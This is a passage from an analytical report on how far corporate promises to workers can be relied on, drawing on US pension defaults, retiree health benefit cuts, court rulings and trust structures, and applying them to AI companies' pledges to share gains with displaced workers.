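The companies also saved cash by using credit balances. An employer that paid in more than the minimum, or whose investments did well, earned a credit that it could use later instead of a contribution. The credit kept its value even if the investments behind it lost most of theirs. Bethlehem started 2000 with $980 million in credits and paid no cash into its plan for three years. Its credits fell to $711 million, then $508 million, then $122 million, and the plan ended up more than $4 billion short. United paid nothing into any of its four plans from 2000 to 2002.

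A high reported funding ratio also exempted a company from other duties. Plans above 90% generally owed no extra catch-up contributions and no insurance charge on underfunding. United never had to send its workers a warning notice between 1998 and 2003. Belt called all this "perfectly legal activity".

Belt was asking Congress to pass the administration's pension bill, so he had a reason to stress the worst cases. No accounting rule could have prevented the fall in share prices and interest rates. Pension experts also told GAO that predictable contributions made employers more willing to offer pensions. Still, averaging delayed the demand for cash until the companies could no longer pay. In 2006 Congress shortened the averaging periods and restricted the use of credits by badly funded plans. It also gave most employers seven years to make up a shortfall and gave airlines more time.

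### Insurance and moral hazard

People who have insurance may take more risks because someone else will bear part of the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. A struggling company can offer its workers a bigger pension instead of a raise, and the workers may accept because they know the PBGC insures it. The company also has more reason to make riskier investments with the pension fund, because the PBGC will bear much of any loss. The union, in turn, has less reason to insist on a well-funded plan.

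Ordinary insurers deal with this by charging risky customers more or refusing to cover them. The PBGC can't refuse anyone, and Congress sets its premiums. Bethlehem paid $60 million in premiums over its last ten years and left a claim of $3.7 billion. United paid $75 million over ten years and left a claim of $6.6 billion. If a plan has even a 1% chance of failing in a given year, insuring a $3.7 billion shortfall should cost about $37 million that year. Bethlehem paid an average of $6 million a year.

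The insurer could foresee most of these losses. GAO looked at the PBGC's 41 largest claims for which the employer's credit rating was known. In 39 of them, the employer had a speculative ("junk") rating just before the plan ended. More than 80% of the employers already had such a rating ten years earlier.

#### The LTV case

LTV filed for bankruptcy in 1986. Its main steel pension plans were underfunded by about $2.3 billion, of which the PBGC insured roughly $2.1 billion. The PBGC ended the plans in January 1987. LTV then agreed with the steelworkers' union on new benefits that filled most of the gap between the old pensions and what the PBGC would pay. Retirees would be nearly as well off as before, with the PBGC covering most of the cost.

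The PBGC objected that this would turn its insurance into a subsidy for any company willing to go through bankruptcy. Workers who stand to lose part of their pensions have a strong reason to resist a termination, and that reason disappears if the employer promises to make up their losses. The agency ordered LTV to take the plans back, citing both this concern and the steel industry's recovery. In *PBGC v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld the agency's power to issue such an order.

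LTV took back its plans and paid pensions for more than a decade, but went bankrupt again in 2000. When the PBGC ended LTV's main hourly plan in March 2002, the plan had 52% of the money it needed. The PBGC's *Top 10 Firms Presenting Claims (1975-2005)* lists final claims of $1.96 billion for LTV. After adjusting for inflation, that was about 40% less than the loss the agency had expected in 1987. The ruling delayed the default and reduced the PBGC's loss, but it couldn't make LTV financially sound.

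#### Charging for risk

Congress added a charge for underfunding to the flat premium, starting in 1988. By 2005 the charge was $9 for every $1,000 of shortfall, but plans that reported 90% funding were exempt, so fewer than one in five members belonged to a plan that paid it. Congress ended the exemption in 2006 and later raised the rate, which is now $52.

At 2026 rates, Bethlehem's plan would owe about $82 million a year, more than the company paid in its last decade. Without the cap on the charge per member, the bill would be about $234 million. The charge still doesn't depend on how likely the employer is to fail, so a strong company and a nearly bankrupt one pay the same for the same shortfall. Charging by credit rating would be more accurate, but it would take cash from weak companies when they could least afford it and might push some into default.

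### The insurer's finances

The PBGC's programme for single-employer plans went from a surplus of $9.7 billion in 2000 to a deficit of $23.3 billion in 2004. At the end of September 2025 it had a surplus of $62.2 billion, with $152.3 billion in assets and $90.0 billion in liabilities, according to slides by its current director, Dhillon (2026). That year it took in about $4.2 billion, mostly from premiums, lost only $436 million on new and expected failures, and paid $6.4 billion to nearly 926,000 retirees.

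Higher premiums and better-funded plans have helped the agency's finances, but the programme also covers fewer people, down from about 35 million in 2004 to 18.4 million today. Employers with sound plans can now fairly complain that they are paying for risks that have largely passed, although the agency also looked healthy in 2000.

A separate programme covers multiemployer plans, which several companies in an industry run jointly with a union. According to the Congressional Research Service, the PBGC lends these plans money once they run out, rather than taking them over. Its guarantee is also much lower, at $12,870 a year for someone with 30 years' service. In 2020 the programme had a deficit of almost $64 billion and was expected to run out of money within a few years.

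Congress rescued the multiemployer programme in 2021 with taxpayers' money. Each eligible plan receives a lump sum large enough to pay full benefits through 2051, and doesn't have to repay it. By September 2025 the PBGC had approved $74.1 billion for 174 applications, and the programme had a surplus of $2.6 billion. Law360's *PBGC Accused Of Mismanaging Pension Bailout Program* reports that 22 terminated plans still seeking inclusion have sued over $450 million that they say the agency is unlawfully holding up.

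The rescue paid people more than they were insured for. Delphi's salaried retirees wanted the same treatment, which would have cost about an eightieth as much, but they didn't get it. Recipients therefore can't sensibly count on a government rescue when estimating what a promise is worth.

### Taking money out of overfunded plans

In the 1980s, high share prices and interest rates left many pension funds with more money than they needed to pay the benefits workers had earned so far. An employer could close such a plan, buy annuities to cover those benefits and keep the rest. American companies took about $20 billion through these transactions, called reversions, during the decade.

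Workers kept every dollar they were legally owed, but many had expected more. Suppose a 45-year-old has worked for 20 years under a plan that pays 1.5% of final salary for each year. She earns $50,000, so if the plan closes now, she will get $15,000 a year from age 65. If it had stayed open and her salary had doubled by then, the same 20 years would have earned her $30,000 a year. She may have accepted lower pay when she was young because she expected the plan to continue, though no contract required it to.

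In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers based a theory of takeovers on promises of this kind. They argued that a company does better if its workers and suppliers trust it, so shareholders benefit from managers who keep unwritten promises even when breaking them would be profitable. Once workers have done their part, keeping those promises costs the company money. A hostile bidder, who buys the company against its managers' wishes, can replace the managers and break the promises. The bidder can afford to offer shareholders a high price because some of the money will come from the workers. On this view, part of the gain from a takeover is only a transfer from workers to shareholders, and the broken promises do lasting damage because workers elsewhere learn not to trust their employers.

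#### Testing the theory

Pension reversions leave a record, unlike most ways of breaking an unwritten promise, so Jeffrey Pontiff, Shleifer and Michael Weisbach used them to test whether buyers break such promises in *Reversions of Excess Pension Assets after Takeovers* (1990). Among the 1980s takeovers they studied, 15.1% of hostile ones led to a reversion within two years, compared with 8.4% of friendly ones. Where a reversion took place, it was worth about 11% of the premium the buyer had paid over the earlier share price.

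The difference between hostile and friendly deals fits the theory. But if about 15% of hostile takeovers led to a reversion, and each reversion was worth about 11% of the takeover's premium, reversions paid for less than 2% of hostile premiums overall. Pension money can't have been the main reason for most of these takeovers, though buyers may also have broken promises about wages or job security, which the test didn't measure.

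Critics disputed whether a reversion breaks a promise. Jeremy Bulow had argued in *What Are Corporate Pension Liabilities?* (1982) that an employer's real debt is only what it would owe if the plan ended today. If workers understood this when they agreed their wages, they lost nothing they had paid for. The employer also has to make up any shortfall, so it seems fair that it should keep a surplus. Joshua Rosett's *Do Union Wealth Concessions Explain Takeover Premiums?* (1990) studied union contracts and found that lower wages explained only a small part of the premiums buyers paid. But Mitchell Petersen, in *Pension Reversions and Worker-Stockholder Wealth Transfers* (1992), used data on individual plans and found evidence that companies did use reversions to take wealth from workers. Such transfers probably happened, but they don't explain the takeover boom.

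A takeover could also put pensions that workers had already earned at risk. Maxxam, the investor Charles Hurwitz's company, bought Pacific Lumber in 1986, then closed its pension plan and collected a surplus of more than $50 million. Maxxam bought the workers' annuities from Executive Life, an insurer that had invested heavily in junk bonds, including some that had financed the takeover. California regulators seized Executive Life in 1991 and temporarily cut its annuity payments to 70%. The PBGC doesn't insure annuities, so the workers had lost its protection when Maxxam closed the plan.

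#### The tax on withdrawals

Congress put a 10% tax on reversions in 1986, on top of ordinary income tax, and raised it to 15% in 1988. In 1990 it raised the rate to 50%, or 20% for an employer that shared enough of the surplus with its workers, for example by moving a quarter of it into a replacement plan. Corporate income tax was then 34%, so a company that withdrew $100 million and shared nothing would keep $16 million, and large reversions almost stopped.

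The tax gives employers less reason to build up a surplus, because they can't get it back. Until 2006 the law also limited how much employers could contribute and deduct from their taxes. These rules discouraged companies from saving in the 1990s for the losses that came after 2000. A penalty on withdrawals therefore works best on a company that has already handed over the money, because it may lead other companies to contribute less.

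### When the promise depends on the company's success

Pension records give a rough idea of how often employers fail to pay. Belt reported that the PBGC took over about 2,000 underfunded plans between 1986 and 2004. The number of plans fell from about 112,000 to 30,000 over those years, so roughly 0.15% failed each year. The rate was about 0.5% in 2002, a very bad year, and 0.14% in 2025. These rates understate how often companies fail, because an employer with a fully funded plan can go bankrupt without defaulting on its pensions. Companies with junk ratings have defaulted on their debts at a rate of about 4% a year. An AI company that depends on investors to pay for its computing may be more like a junk-rated company than an employer with a pension plan, even if its shares are worth a great deal.

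In the three defaults, the pension funds held between 42 and 50 cents for each dollar owed, and insurance added roughly 40 cents more. The companies contributed very little. At Delphi, the PBGC recovered about 6 cents for each dollar of the shortfall. No insurer backs a gain-sharing pledge, so a recipient with an ordinary contract might expect something like those 6 cents.

Suppose a company with a 4% yearly chance of failing promises to pay 100 in thirty years. If it sets nothing aside and recipients recover 6% after a failure, the expected payment is about 34. If it puts half the money into safe investments in an independent trust at the start, the expected payment is about 67.

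Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would not provide that protection in its present form. It holds Anthropic's own shares, which would probably be worthless in a bankruptcy. Selling them early and buying other investments wouldn't solve the problem, because Anthropic owns the Fund and Anthropic's creditors could claim whatever the Fund held.

A sale raises a similar difficulty. If a buyer paid cash for every Anthropic share, an independent charity that held 5% would receive its part of the price, whereas a subsidiary would pass to the buyer with the rest of the company. The founders' special share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust make a hostile bid for Anthropic very hard, so the more realistic risk is a friendly sale or a later board with different priorities. The Fund doesn't yet owe anyone anything, so in pension terms all its money is surplus, and Anthropic would pay no 50% tax if it took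 the shares back.

A buyer may not need to acquire the company to get what it wants. International Steel bought Bethlehem's mills without taking on its pension debts. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid about $650 million, largely to license its technology. Inflection continued as a much smaller business. If a company that had made a pledge did a similar deal, the pledge would stay with what remained of the company. The drafters could guard against this by making the pledge fall due when the company sells or licenses most of its technology, as well as when it sells its shares.

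Competition creates a further risk, which pensions faced only in part. The heads of other airlines complained that United would have an unfair advantage once it shed its pensions, and warned that they might have to shed theirs too. With AI, the company whose products displace a worker may not be the one that made the pledge. A translator could lose her clients to one developer's model while a second developer, which had promised to help her, loses its own customers to the first.

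Pooling would reduce that risk. Suppose five AI companies have equal chances of dominating the industry, and the winner will be worth $10 trillion and the others nothing. If only one of them pledges 5% of its shares, displaced workers have a one in five chance of sharing $500 billion. If each of the five pledges 1%, the workers are certain to share $100 billion. The expected amount is the same, and no company gives up more than 1%. Such a pool would also largely avoid the PBGC's moral hazard problem, because it wouldn't promise a fixed sum that a failing member could leave the others to pay.

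## Can the company change its mind? Cuts to retiree health benefits

In 1988, General Motors (GM) earned a record $4.9 billion and began charging salaried retirees for part of their medical care, although its booklets had promised to pay for their coverage "for your lifetime". The companies behind the big pension defaults had run out of money, but many companies that cut retiree health benefits could have kept paying.

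### Why the law treated health benefits differently

ERISA lets a company stop a worker from earning more pension, but forbids it to reduce the pension she has already earned. Congress exempted health plans from this rule and from the vesting and funding rules. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1995 that employers can generally change or end such plans "for any reason at any time".

The Congressional Research Service's *The Effect of Firm Bankruptcy on Retiree Benefits* (2015) reports that no public agency insures retiree health benefits. Most employers paid for these benefits out of current income, and in 1984 Congress limited the tax deductions for setting money aside to cover them. So there was usually no trust fund or insurer, and only the wording of a company's promise could prevent it from ending the benefits.

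### How many employers stopped

KFF, a health policy research organisation, surveys firms with 200 or more workers. The table shows what share of the firms that offer health benefits also cover at least some retirees. The figures from 2020 to 2023 come from KFF's *Section 11* (2023), and the last figure comes from KFF's *Section 11* (2024). An insurers' association collected the 1988 figure, so the comparison over the whole period is approximate.

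| Year | Large firms offering retiree health benefits |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 66% |
| 1991 | 46% |
| 1993 | 36% |
| 1998 | 40% |
| 2010 | 28% |
| 2020 | 29% |
| 2021 | 27% |
| 2022 | 21% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 24% |

A fall from 66% to 24% over 36 years is equivalent to losing about 2.8% of the remaining firms each year, while about 0.15% of insured pension plans failed each year between 1986 and 2004. Before discounting, a promise of 100 due in thirty years has an expected value of about 43 at the 2.8% rate and about 96 at the 0.15% rate.

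The 2.8% is only a rough guide to the risk that a company will change its mind. It overstates the danger to people who had already retired, because many employers closed their plans to new workers and kept paying for existing retirees. But it understates the danger in another way, because a firm that doubled its retirees' premiums still counts as offering cover. The losses also ran at about 11% a year between 1988 and 1993 and little more than 1% a year after that, so a steady yearly rate doesn't show the risk that many companies will withdraw their promises at the same time.

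A new employee has worse prospects than the KFF figures suggest. Mercer's *The surprising impact of offering retiree medical benefits* (2025) found that in 2023 only 17% of employers with 500 or more workers had a plan open to new hires that covered retirees before Medicare, the federal insurance that starts at 65, and 13% had one that provided coverage alongside Medicare. Small firms seldom offer either. Jones Day cites federal data showing that 13% of all private employers covered retirees in 2005.

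### Did an accounting rule cause the cuts?

Until the early 1990s most companies recorded retirees' medical costs only when they paid them. In December 1990 the board that sets American accounting standards issued FAS 106, which required employers to record the cost while employees were still working, as they did with pensions. The rule took effect for most large companies in 1993.

Suppose a company pays $5 million a year for its retirees' medical care, and the coverage that workers and retirees have earned so far has a present value of $100 million. Under the old method, the company recorded the $5 million it paid as its yearly expense. Under FAS 106, it might record $4 million for coverage newly earned that year, $8 million for interest on the existing obligation at 8%, and $5 million for spreading that obligation over 20 years. The expense rises to $17 million and reported profit falls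 by $12 million, but the company still pays $5 million in cash.

A company could also record the whole existing obligation at once. GM did so in 1992, and the after-tax charge of $20.8 billion made up most of its loss that year, then the largest annual loss in American corporate history. Companies that chose to spread the cost could keep part of the debt off their balance sheets until the rules changed again in 2006.

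Managers often blamed FAS 106 when they cut benefits. Mercer, which advises employers on benefit plans, also links the rule to the closing of plans to new hires, which it dates to 1993. The rule could plausibly have led to cuts because it put a dollar figure on a promise that many boards had never measured. A company that reduced the promise could report a smaller debt and higher profits in later years.

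The timing fits only partly. The share of large firms offering cover fell by ten percentage points between 1991 and 1993, as companies prepared for the rule. But it had already fallen by twenty points between 1988 and 1991, when the rule was mainly a draft, published in 1989. GM announced cuts in 1987. Medical costs were rising quickly throughout these years, which would have given companies a reason to cut benefits under any accounting method.

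Governments had no rule like FAS 106 until the late 2000s, and most American states kept covering retired employees through the 1990s. That fits the view that FAS 106 contributed to companies' cuts, though states also had stronger unions and could raise taxes. The rule probably brought forward many cuts and made some larger, but it can't have been enough by itself. An earlier standard already made companies record pension costs as workers earned them, yet ERISA still stopped them from cutting earned pensions.

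### How courts read the wording

#### Yard-Man, 1983

*Who Killed Yard-Man?* recounts how a manufacturer, Yard-Man, told its union that it was closing a factory and would stop paying for retirees' medical benefits. The company had agreed in the union contract that it "will provide insurance benefits equal to the active group benefits" for former employees once they reached 65, with no end date given. The company argued that the benefits ended when the contract expired.

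The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, ruled for the retirees, who kept their cover. *International Union v. Cadillac Malleable Iron Company* (1984), a later decision by the same court, quotes the reasoning that made the earlier case famous. The court reasoned that retiree benefits are "status" benefits, so if a contract grants them to people because they are retired, the parties probably meant them to last as long as those people stay retired. It added that this inference would not be enough without other evidence.

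The court in the Cadillac case had plenty of other evidence. Through seven contracts and three strikes with the union, the company had never suggested that retirees' insurance was for anything less than life. Later judges in the circuit relied more on the inference itself. For three decades, unionised retirees in those four states had a better chance of keeping their benefits than retirees elsewhere.

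#### General Motors, 1998

GM's salaried retirees had no union contract, so they relied on what the company had told them. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Sprague v. General Motors Corporation* (1998), GM promised basic health cover at its expense "for your lifetime" in a series of booklets. In many of those booklets, GM also reserved the right to "amend, change or terminate" its plans.

Starting in 1988, GM imposed a yearly deductible of $200 for a single person and $250 for a family, plus 20% of further bills until the patient's share reached $500. A family could therefore pay up to $750 a year for care that had been free. GM also dropped cover for eye care and hearing aids, but improved some other benefits. The retirees who sued wanted to represent about 84,000 people.

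About 50,000 of them had retired early at GM's request. Wiedenbeck explains in *Unbelievable* that foreign competition had led the company to shrink its salaried workforce, and that it offered better pensions to those who left. GM staff also told many of them, in interviews or letters, that the company would pay for their health insurance for life. They argued that they had made a separate bargain by giving up their jobs in exchange for the package.

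The court ruled for GM. It saw no contradiction between the two statements in the booklets, because a retiree could be entitled to free cover for life under the current plan while the company remained free to change the plan. It quoted an earlier ruling, *In re Unisys Corp. Retiree Medical Ben. ERISA Litigation*, in which the computer company's retirees had benefits "for life provided the company chose not to terminate the plans". Unisys had reserved the right to end the benefits "for any reason". Spoken assurances from GM's staff didn't help its retirees either, because ERISA requires a written plan and the court would not let conversations override it.

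Eight of the thirteen judges rejected the early retirees' claims. Judge Lively, one of the five who disagreed, thought the retirees had left early in exchange for their cover, and that GM should have told them it might later withdraw it. Chief Judge Martin summed up the result as "heads, General Motors wins; tails, the employees lose". He pointed out that booklets given to working employees between 1974 and 1985 had promised lifetime cover without reserving any right to change it.

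A few early retirees had asked GM directly whether their health benefits could change, and GM's staff apparently said yes. The majority said the case would have been different if the answer had been misleading. In 1996, the Supreme Court had allowed workers to sue another employer, Varity, for deliberately misleading them about the security of their benefits. It is therefore worth asking a company in writing whether it can cancel a pledge.

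GM used its freedom again in January 2009, when it ended health coverage for salaried retirees over 65 and raised their pensions by $300 a month.

#### M&G Polymers, 2015

OnLabor's *Determining Whether Retiree Benefits Vest for Life* describes the case of about 500 retirees from a polyester plant in Apple Grove, West Virginia. M&G Polymers bought the plant from Shell in 2000. Its union contract promised "a full Company contribution" towards health care for retirees with enough age and service, but didn't specify how long the contributions would last. Earlier owners had kept paying until retirees died.

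In 2006 M&G announced that retirees would have to contribute to the cost of their health coverage. The charge was $144.44 a month for those old enough for Medicare and $856.22 for younger retirees. By 2011 the charges had risen to $452.01 and $957.92. At the 2011 rate, a retiree on Medicare with a pension of $15,000 a year would have paid more than a third of it for coverage. Freel Tackett, after whom the case is named, had helped negotiate three of the plant's contracts and believed they guaranteed coverage for life.

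The Sixth Circuit sided with the retirees, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned it. Justice Thomas wrote that courts must read a union contract like any other contract. A contractual duty normally ends with the contract, and a judge may not infer a lifetime promise from a contract's silence. The ruling ended the inference that grew out of Yard-Man.

Four justices added a qualification more favourable to retirees. According to the ABA Journal's *6th Circuit botched contract law by favoring retiree benefits*, Justice Ginsburg wrote that no rule requires "clear and express" language for benefits to vest. If a contract is ambiguous, a court may look at how the parties bargained. She also pointed to a clause covering a surviving spouse until death or remarriage, which would be odd if the benefit expired every few years.

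The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether these retirees had lifetime benefits. The appeals court then told the trial judge to start again without a "thumb on the scale" for either side (BenefitsLink, 2016). M&G filed for bankruptcy in 2017. PLANSPONSOR reports that under the new approach, a large group of retirees from the tap maker Moen had already lost health benefits that a lower court had awarded them under the old inference.

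#### CNH, 2018

The U.S. Supreme Court's *CNH Industrial N. V. v. Reese* (2018) ended a 14-year dispute. The 1998 union contract at CNH, which makes farm and construction machinery, gave health benefits to "employees who retire under the … Pension Plan", while life insurance and other coverage stopped at retirement. The contract expired in May 2004, and the health plan "ran concurrently" with it.

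Retirees argued that tying health cover to a lifelong pension implied lifelong health cover. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the contract was at least ambiguous, and found outside evidence that both sides had meant the benefits to last for life. But the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the end date applied to everything in the contract unless the contract said otherwise, so the right to health benefits had expired in 2004. Employees who had retired between 1994 and 2004, and surviving spouses, lost their claim to lifetime cover.

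GM's retirees lost because a reservation-of-rights clause let the company change the plan. CNH's retirees lost because their contract had an end date and didn't exempt their health benefits from it. A company can therefore remain free to cut retiree benefits without such a clause.

### Rising costs and work already done

Employers have a serious argument for keeping that freedom. An actuary can estimate what a pension will cost, but a promise of full medical cover commits the company to pay for treatments that nobody has invented yet, at prices it can't control. Cover that costs $3,000 a year today will cost about $14,000 a year in twenty years if the cost grows by 8% a year. A federal appeals court in New York explained in *Moore v. Metropolitan Life* (1988) that Congress had declined to make health benefits vest for this reason. The judges in the GM case added that employers might offer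 fewer benefits if informal assurances could bind them.

Retirees answer that they had already earned their medical cover by accepting lower wages in return for it. At 70, they can't easily earn the money to replace the insurance. The Yard-Man court called such benefits delayed compensation. The accounting standard FAS 106 treated them the same way, so it required employers to record the cost during employees' working years. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in the M&G case because ERISA defines pensions, but not medical plans, as a way of deferring income.

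Both sides raise real concerns, and a contract can allow for both. The Sixth Circuit tried to do this in 2009, at an earlier stage of the CNH case. It held that the retirees had cover for life but that CNH could make reasonable changes to it. The new benefits had to be "reasonably commensurate" with the old ones, fit changes in medicine, and roughly match what current employees received. CNH could have moved retirees into a managed-care plan that met these conditions, but could not have cancelled their cover.

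An employer can also promise a fixed amount, such as $3,000 a year for life towards each retiree's insurance. The retiree then bears the risk of higher medical prices, and the company knows roughly what it owes. Because this option exists, an employer that reasonably declines to guarantee full cover because of rising costs still has little reason to keep the right to cancel everything.

They are an even weaker reason for a company to keep the right to cancel a gain-sharing pledge. A company that promises a fixed number of shares doesn't have to hand over more of them when prices rise. If those shares become more valuable, so do the shares held by the company's other owners. A founder who describes a pledge as "voluntary, revocable" may have other reasons for caution, such as a change in family circumstances or doubts about who will receive the money, but a limited right to change the recipient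 or the timing would address many of these concerns.

### What bankruptcy law added

LTV, the steelmaker whose pension plans led to a Supreme Court case, filed for bankruptcy on 17 July 1986 and immediately stopped health and life insurance benefits for about 78,000 retirees. It said bankruptcy law didn't let it pay them, because they were ordinary creditors with claims from before the filing. Some retirees were in the middle of medical treatment. Steelworkers went on strike at one of LTV's Indiana mills, and within weeks a judge allowed the company to resume payments.

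Congress first passed temporary measures, then added section 1114 to the Bankruptcy Code in 1988. A company in Chapter 11 must now keep paying retiree health benefits until it reaches a deal with the retirees' representative or a judge approves a change. It must make a proposal and negotiate. The judge can approve the change only if the company needs it to reorganise, the proposal treats everyone affected fairly, and the representative has refused it without good cause. The section protects retirees whether or not they have a union.

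This gives retirees time and a role in the negotiations, but it doesn't provide any money. The Congressional Research Service notes that employers usually can't fund any retiree health benefits in a Chapter 7 liquidation.

Courts disagree about whether section 1114 protects benefits that the company could have cancelled outside bankruptcy. In 2009 a judge in New York let Delphi, a car-parts maker, end health cover for about 15,000 salaried retirees, largely because the company had reserved the right to do so. Many of these retirees later lost part of their pensions too. But a year after the Delphi decision, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in a case about Visteon, another car-parts maker, that the section covers all retiree health benefits, whatever the plan says. In the states where that ruling applies, retirees whose plan can be cancelled at will have more protection during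 their former employer's bankruptcy than they had before it.

In 2005, Congress also required judges to restore retiree benefits that an insolvent company cuts in the 180 days before it files for bankruptcy, unless fairness clearly favours the cut.

### The coal miners' exception

Retired coal miners are the main group for whom Congress turned a doubtful promise of health care into a legal duty. After miners went on strike in the spring of 1946, President Truman seized the mines, and his interior secretary, Julius Krug, signed an agreement with John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers. The agreement created a welfare and retirement fund, paid for by a charge of five cents per ton of coal, and a separate medical fund. Because the government had taken part in the deal, miners later had a claim on Congress that GM's retirees never had.

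Several employers paid into the same funds, so a miner's benefits didn't depend on one company surviving. Union contracts from 1974 onwards more explicitly promised miners health care for life. But companies closed mines or left the industry, and those that stayed had to support a growing number of "orphaned" retirees whose former employers no longer contributed. Each departure raised the cost for the rest and gave them a stronger reason to leave too.

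In 1989 miners struck against Pittston, a coal company that had stopped health benefits for about 1,500 retirees, widows and disabled miners. The ten-month strike led the labour secretary, Elizabeth Dole, to appoint a commission, which concluded that miners had a legitimate expectation of health care for life.

In the Coal Act of 1992, Congress merged the older health funds into a Combined Fund and set up a second plan for miners who retired later. The law assigned retirees to the companies they had once worked for, including companies that had stopped mining coal, and charged those companies a yearly premium for each retiree. Since the duty to pay came from a statute, a company could not get out of it by changing its plan or letting a contract expire.

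#### How far back Congress could reach

Eastern Enterprises mined coal until 1965, when it moved the business into a subsidiary that it later sold. Under the Coal Act, the government made Eastern responsible for the health premiums of more than 1,000 retirees who had worked for it before 1966. Those premiums were more than $5 million for one year.

The Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Four justices held that the law took Eastern's property without compensation, because it imposed a heavy cost on the company for things it had done decades earlier, and Eastern had left the industry before the contracts that promised lifetime benefits. Justice Kennedy disagreed that this was a taking, but thought the retroactive burden violated the constitutional right to due process. The dissenters replied that Eastern had profited from the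 miners' work and had helped create their expectation of lifetime care.

The decision freed companies that had signed only the early contracts, while those that had signed in 1974 or later generally still had to pay. It also limits what a future Congress could do for people displaced by AI. A tax on AI companies' future profits would raise few of the same legal problems. A law that made a particular company pay for workers it displaced twenty years earlier would be easier to challenge. But if the company had publicly promised to help those workers, it would find it harder to argue that it hadn't expected to pay.

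#### Patriot Coal

Peabody Energy, one of the largest American coal companies, created Patriot Coal as a separate business in 2007. The miners' union calculated that Patriot received about 13% of Peabody's coal reserves and 40% of its retiree health obligations. Patriot filed for bankruptcy in July 2012. The next year a judge applied section 1114 and allowed Patriot to replace the retirees' benefits with a trust that would have much less money.

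According to the Congressional Research Service, the court held Peabody responsible for funding the trust because many of the retirees had worked for Peabody. In October 2013 Peabody agreed to pay $310 million over about four years. The trust was a voluntary employees' beneficiary association (VEBA), a type of tax-exempt fund legally separate from the employer. The carmakers also used VEBAs for their retirees. Once a company has made its agreed contribution to a VEBA, it usually owes nothing more. Patriot went bankrupt again in 2015, and Peabody followed in 2016.

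Bankruptcy weakened even the duties in the Coal Act. When Walter Energy, another coal company, sold its mines in bankruptcy, a judge used section 1114 to end its Coal Act premiums. Killian and Schuster (2019), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argued on behalf of the miners' health funds that the premiums were legally a tax, which a bankruptcy judge had no power to block. An appeals court had rejected that argument, and ABI's *Supreme Court Denied Cert on Termination of Retiree Benefits* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

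Taxpayers covered much of what the companies no longer paid. Congress gave the miners' health funds extra federal money in 2006. In 2017 it permanently funded health care for about 22,600 retired miners and family members whose employers had gone bankrupt, and in 2019 it added about 13,000 more. The miners had a national union, senators from coal states in both parties, and a document signed by a cabinet secretary in 1946. Few other retirees had these advantages, and people who lose work to AI in many unrelated trades would find it hard to organise in the same way.

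### Wording to look for

Courts read a promise together with the rest of the document, so a phrase from the second list can cancel one from the first, even if it appears many pages later.

Phrases that create a right:

- "These benefits vest on retirement." The word "vest" says directly what GM's retirees asked the court to infer.
- "The company may not reduce or end this benefit without the recipient's consent."
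- "For the recipient's lifetime, whether or not this agreement expires." CNH's contract had no such exception to its end date.
- "The company shall pay", followed by an amount, a date and a description of who must receive it.

Phrases that withhold one:

- "Reserves the right to amend, change or terminate." This defeated "for your lifetime" at GM.
- "Expects to continue the Program indefinitely." GM's booklets used these words in the 1960s, and they describe only an expectation.
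- "Runs concurrently with this agreement." The benefit ends when the agreement does.
- "Will provide", with no period stated. Since 2015 a court may not treat silence as a promise for life.
- "May, in its discretion." The company can decline every time.

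## Can the money be put beyond the company's reach? Trusts, funds and share stakes

When GM went bankrupt in June 2009, it still owed about $20 billion to a health trust for its retired factory workers, and it paid roughly half of that in shares. It couldn't take back the money it had already put in trust. Even a well-worded promise leaves the money with the company until payment is made, and the company may lose the money before then.

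### Six places to keep the money

Suppose an AI company sets aside $1 billion for displaced workers. How safe the money is depends on where the company puts it.

| Where the money is | Who controls it | Can the company's creditors take it? | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | The company | Yes, in effect | Yes |
| Rabbi trust | A trustee, on terms the company wrote | Yes, if the company is insolvent | Usually not while it is solvent |
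| Irrevocable trust | Trustees | Not normally | No |
| Independent VEBA | Trustees who act for the members | Not normally | No |
| Donor-advised fund | A charity, on the donor's advice | Not normally | No |
| Independent foundation | Its own board | Not normally | No |

A subsidiary leaves the company the most freedom. Anthropic has ruled out using its Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but it owns the Fund, so it could presumably drop that limit.

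A rabbi trust gets its name from a synagogue that set one up for its rabbi, which the tax authorities approved in 1980. Companies mostly use these trusts for executives' deferred pay. New managers can't take the money back, but if the company becomes insolvent, the trustee must hold it for the general creditors. This is deliberate, because an executive whose money was safe from creditors would owe income tax on it straight away. After the boat-engine maker Outboard Marine went bankrupt, a federal appeals court held in 2003 that the money in its executives' trust should go to the general creditors. A rabbi trust could still help the recipients of a pledge a lot if their main worry is that a solvent company will back out.

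With the last four vehicles, the company gives the money away, but creditors can sometimes undo the gift. A bankruptcy court can generally reverse a transfer from the previous two years if the company was insolvent at the time and got too little in return. State laws often extend this to four years. Because the company gets nothing of financial value for a gift, the gift's safety depends mostly on the company's financial health when it was made. If the company funds its pledge only once it is in trouble, creditors may be able to recover the money.

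A VEBA, the kind of benefit trust that Patriot Coal's retirees received, has a narrower use than the other three. The Congressional Research Service's *Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Associations (VEBAs) and Retiree Health Insurance in Unionized Firms* (2010) explains that it can pay for training, severance and unemployment benefits as well as medical care, but its members must share an employment-related bond. So a freelance translator couldn't join a VEBA for an AI company's staff, but a union of call-centre workers could run one for its own members, and an AI company could in principle pay into it.

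Donors to a donor-advised fund can give up more control than they expect. In 2017 the hedge-fund managers Emily and Malcolm Fairbairn gave Fidelity Charitable about $100 million of stock in a small technology company. Fidelity sold the shares so quickly that the price fell, and the Fairbairns sued. A federal judge ruled for Fidelity in 2021.

### Shares that a company holds in itself

Anthropic is a Delaware company, so section 160(c) of Delaware's corporation law governs the votes on shares that a subsidiary like its Fund holds in its parent. Under that section, which FindLaw reproduces, shares that belong to the company, or to an entity it controls, carry no vote and don't count towards a quorum. RASi's *Corporations' Shares* (2021) reports an amendment clarifying that the rule covers subsidiaries that aren't corporations, such as LLCs.

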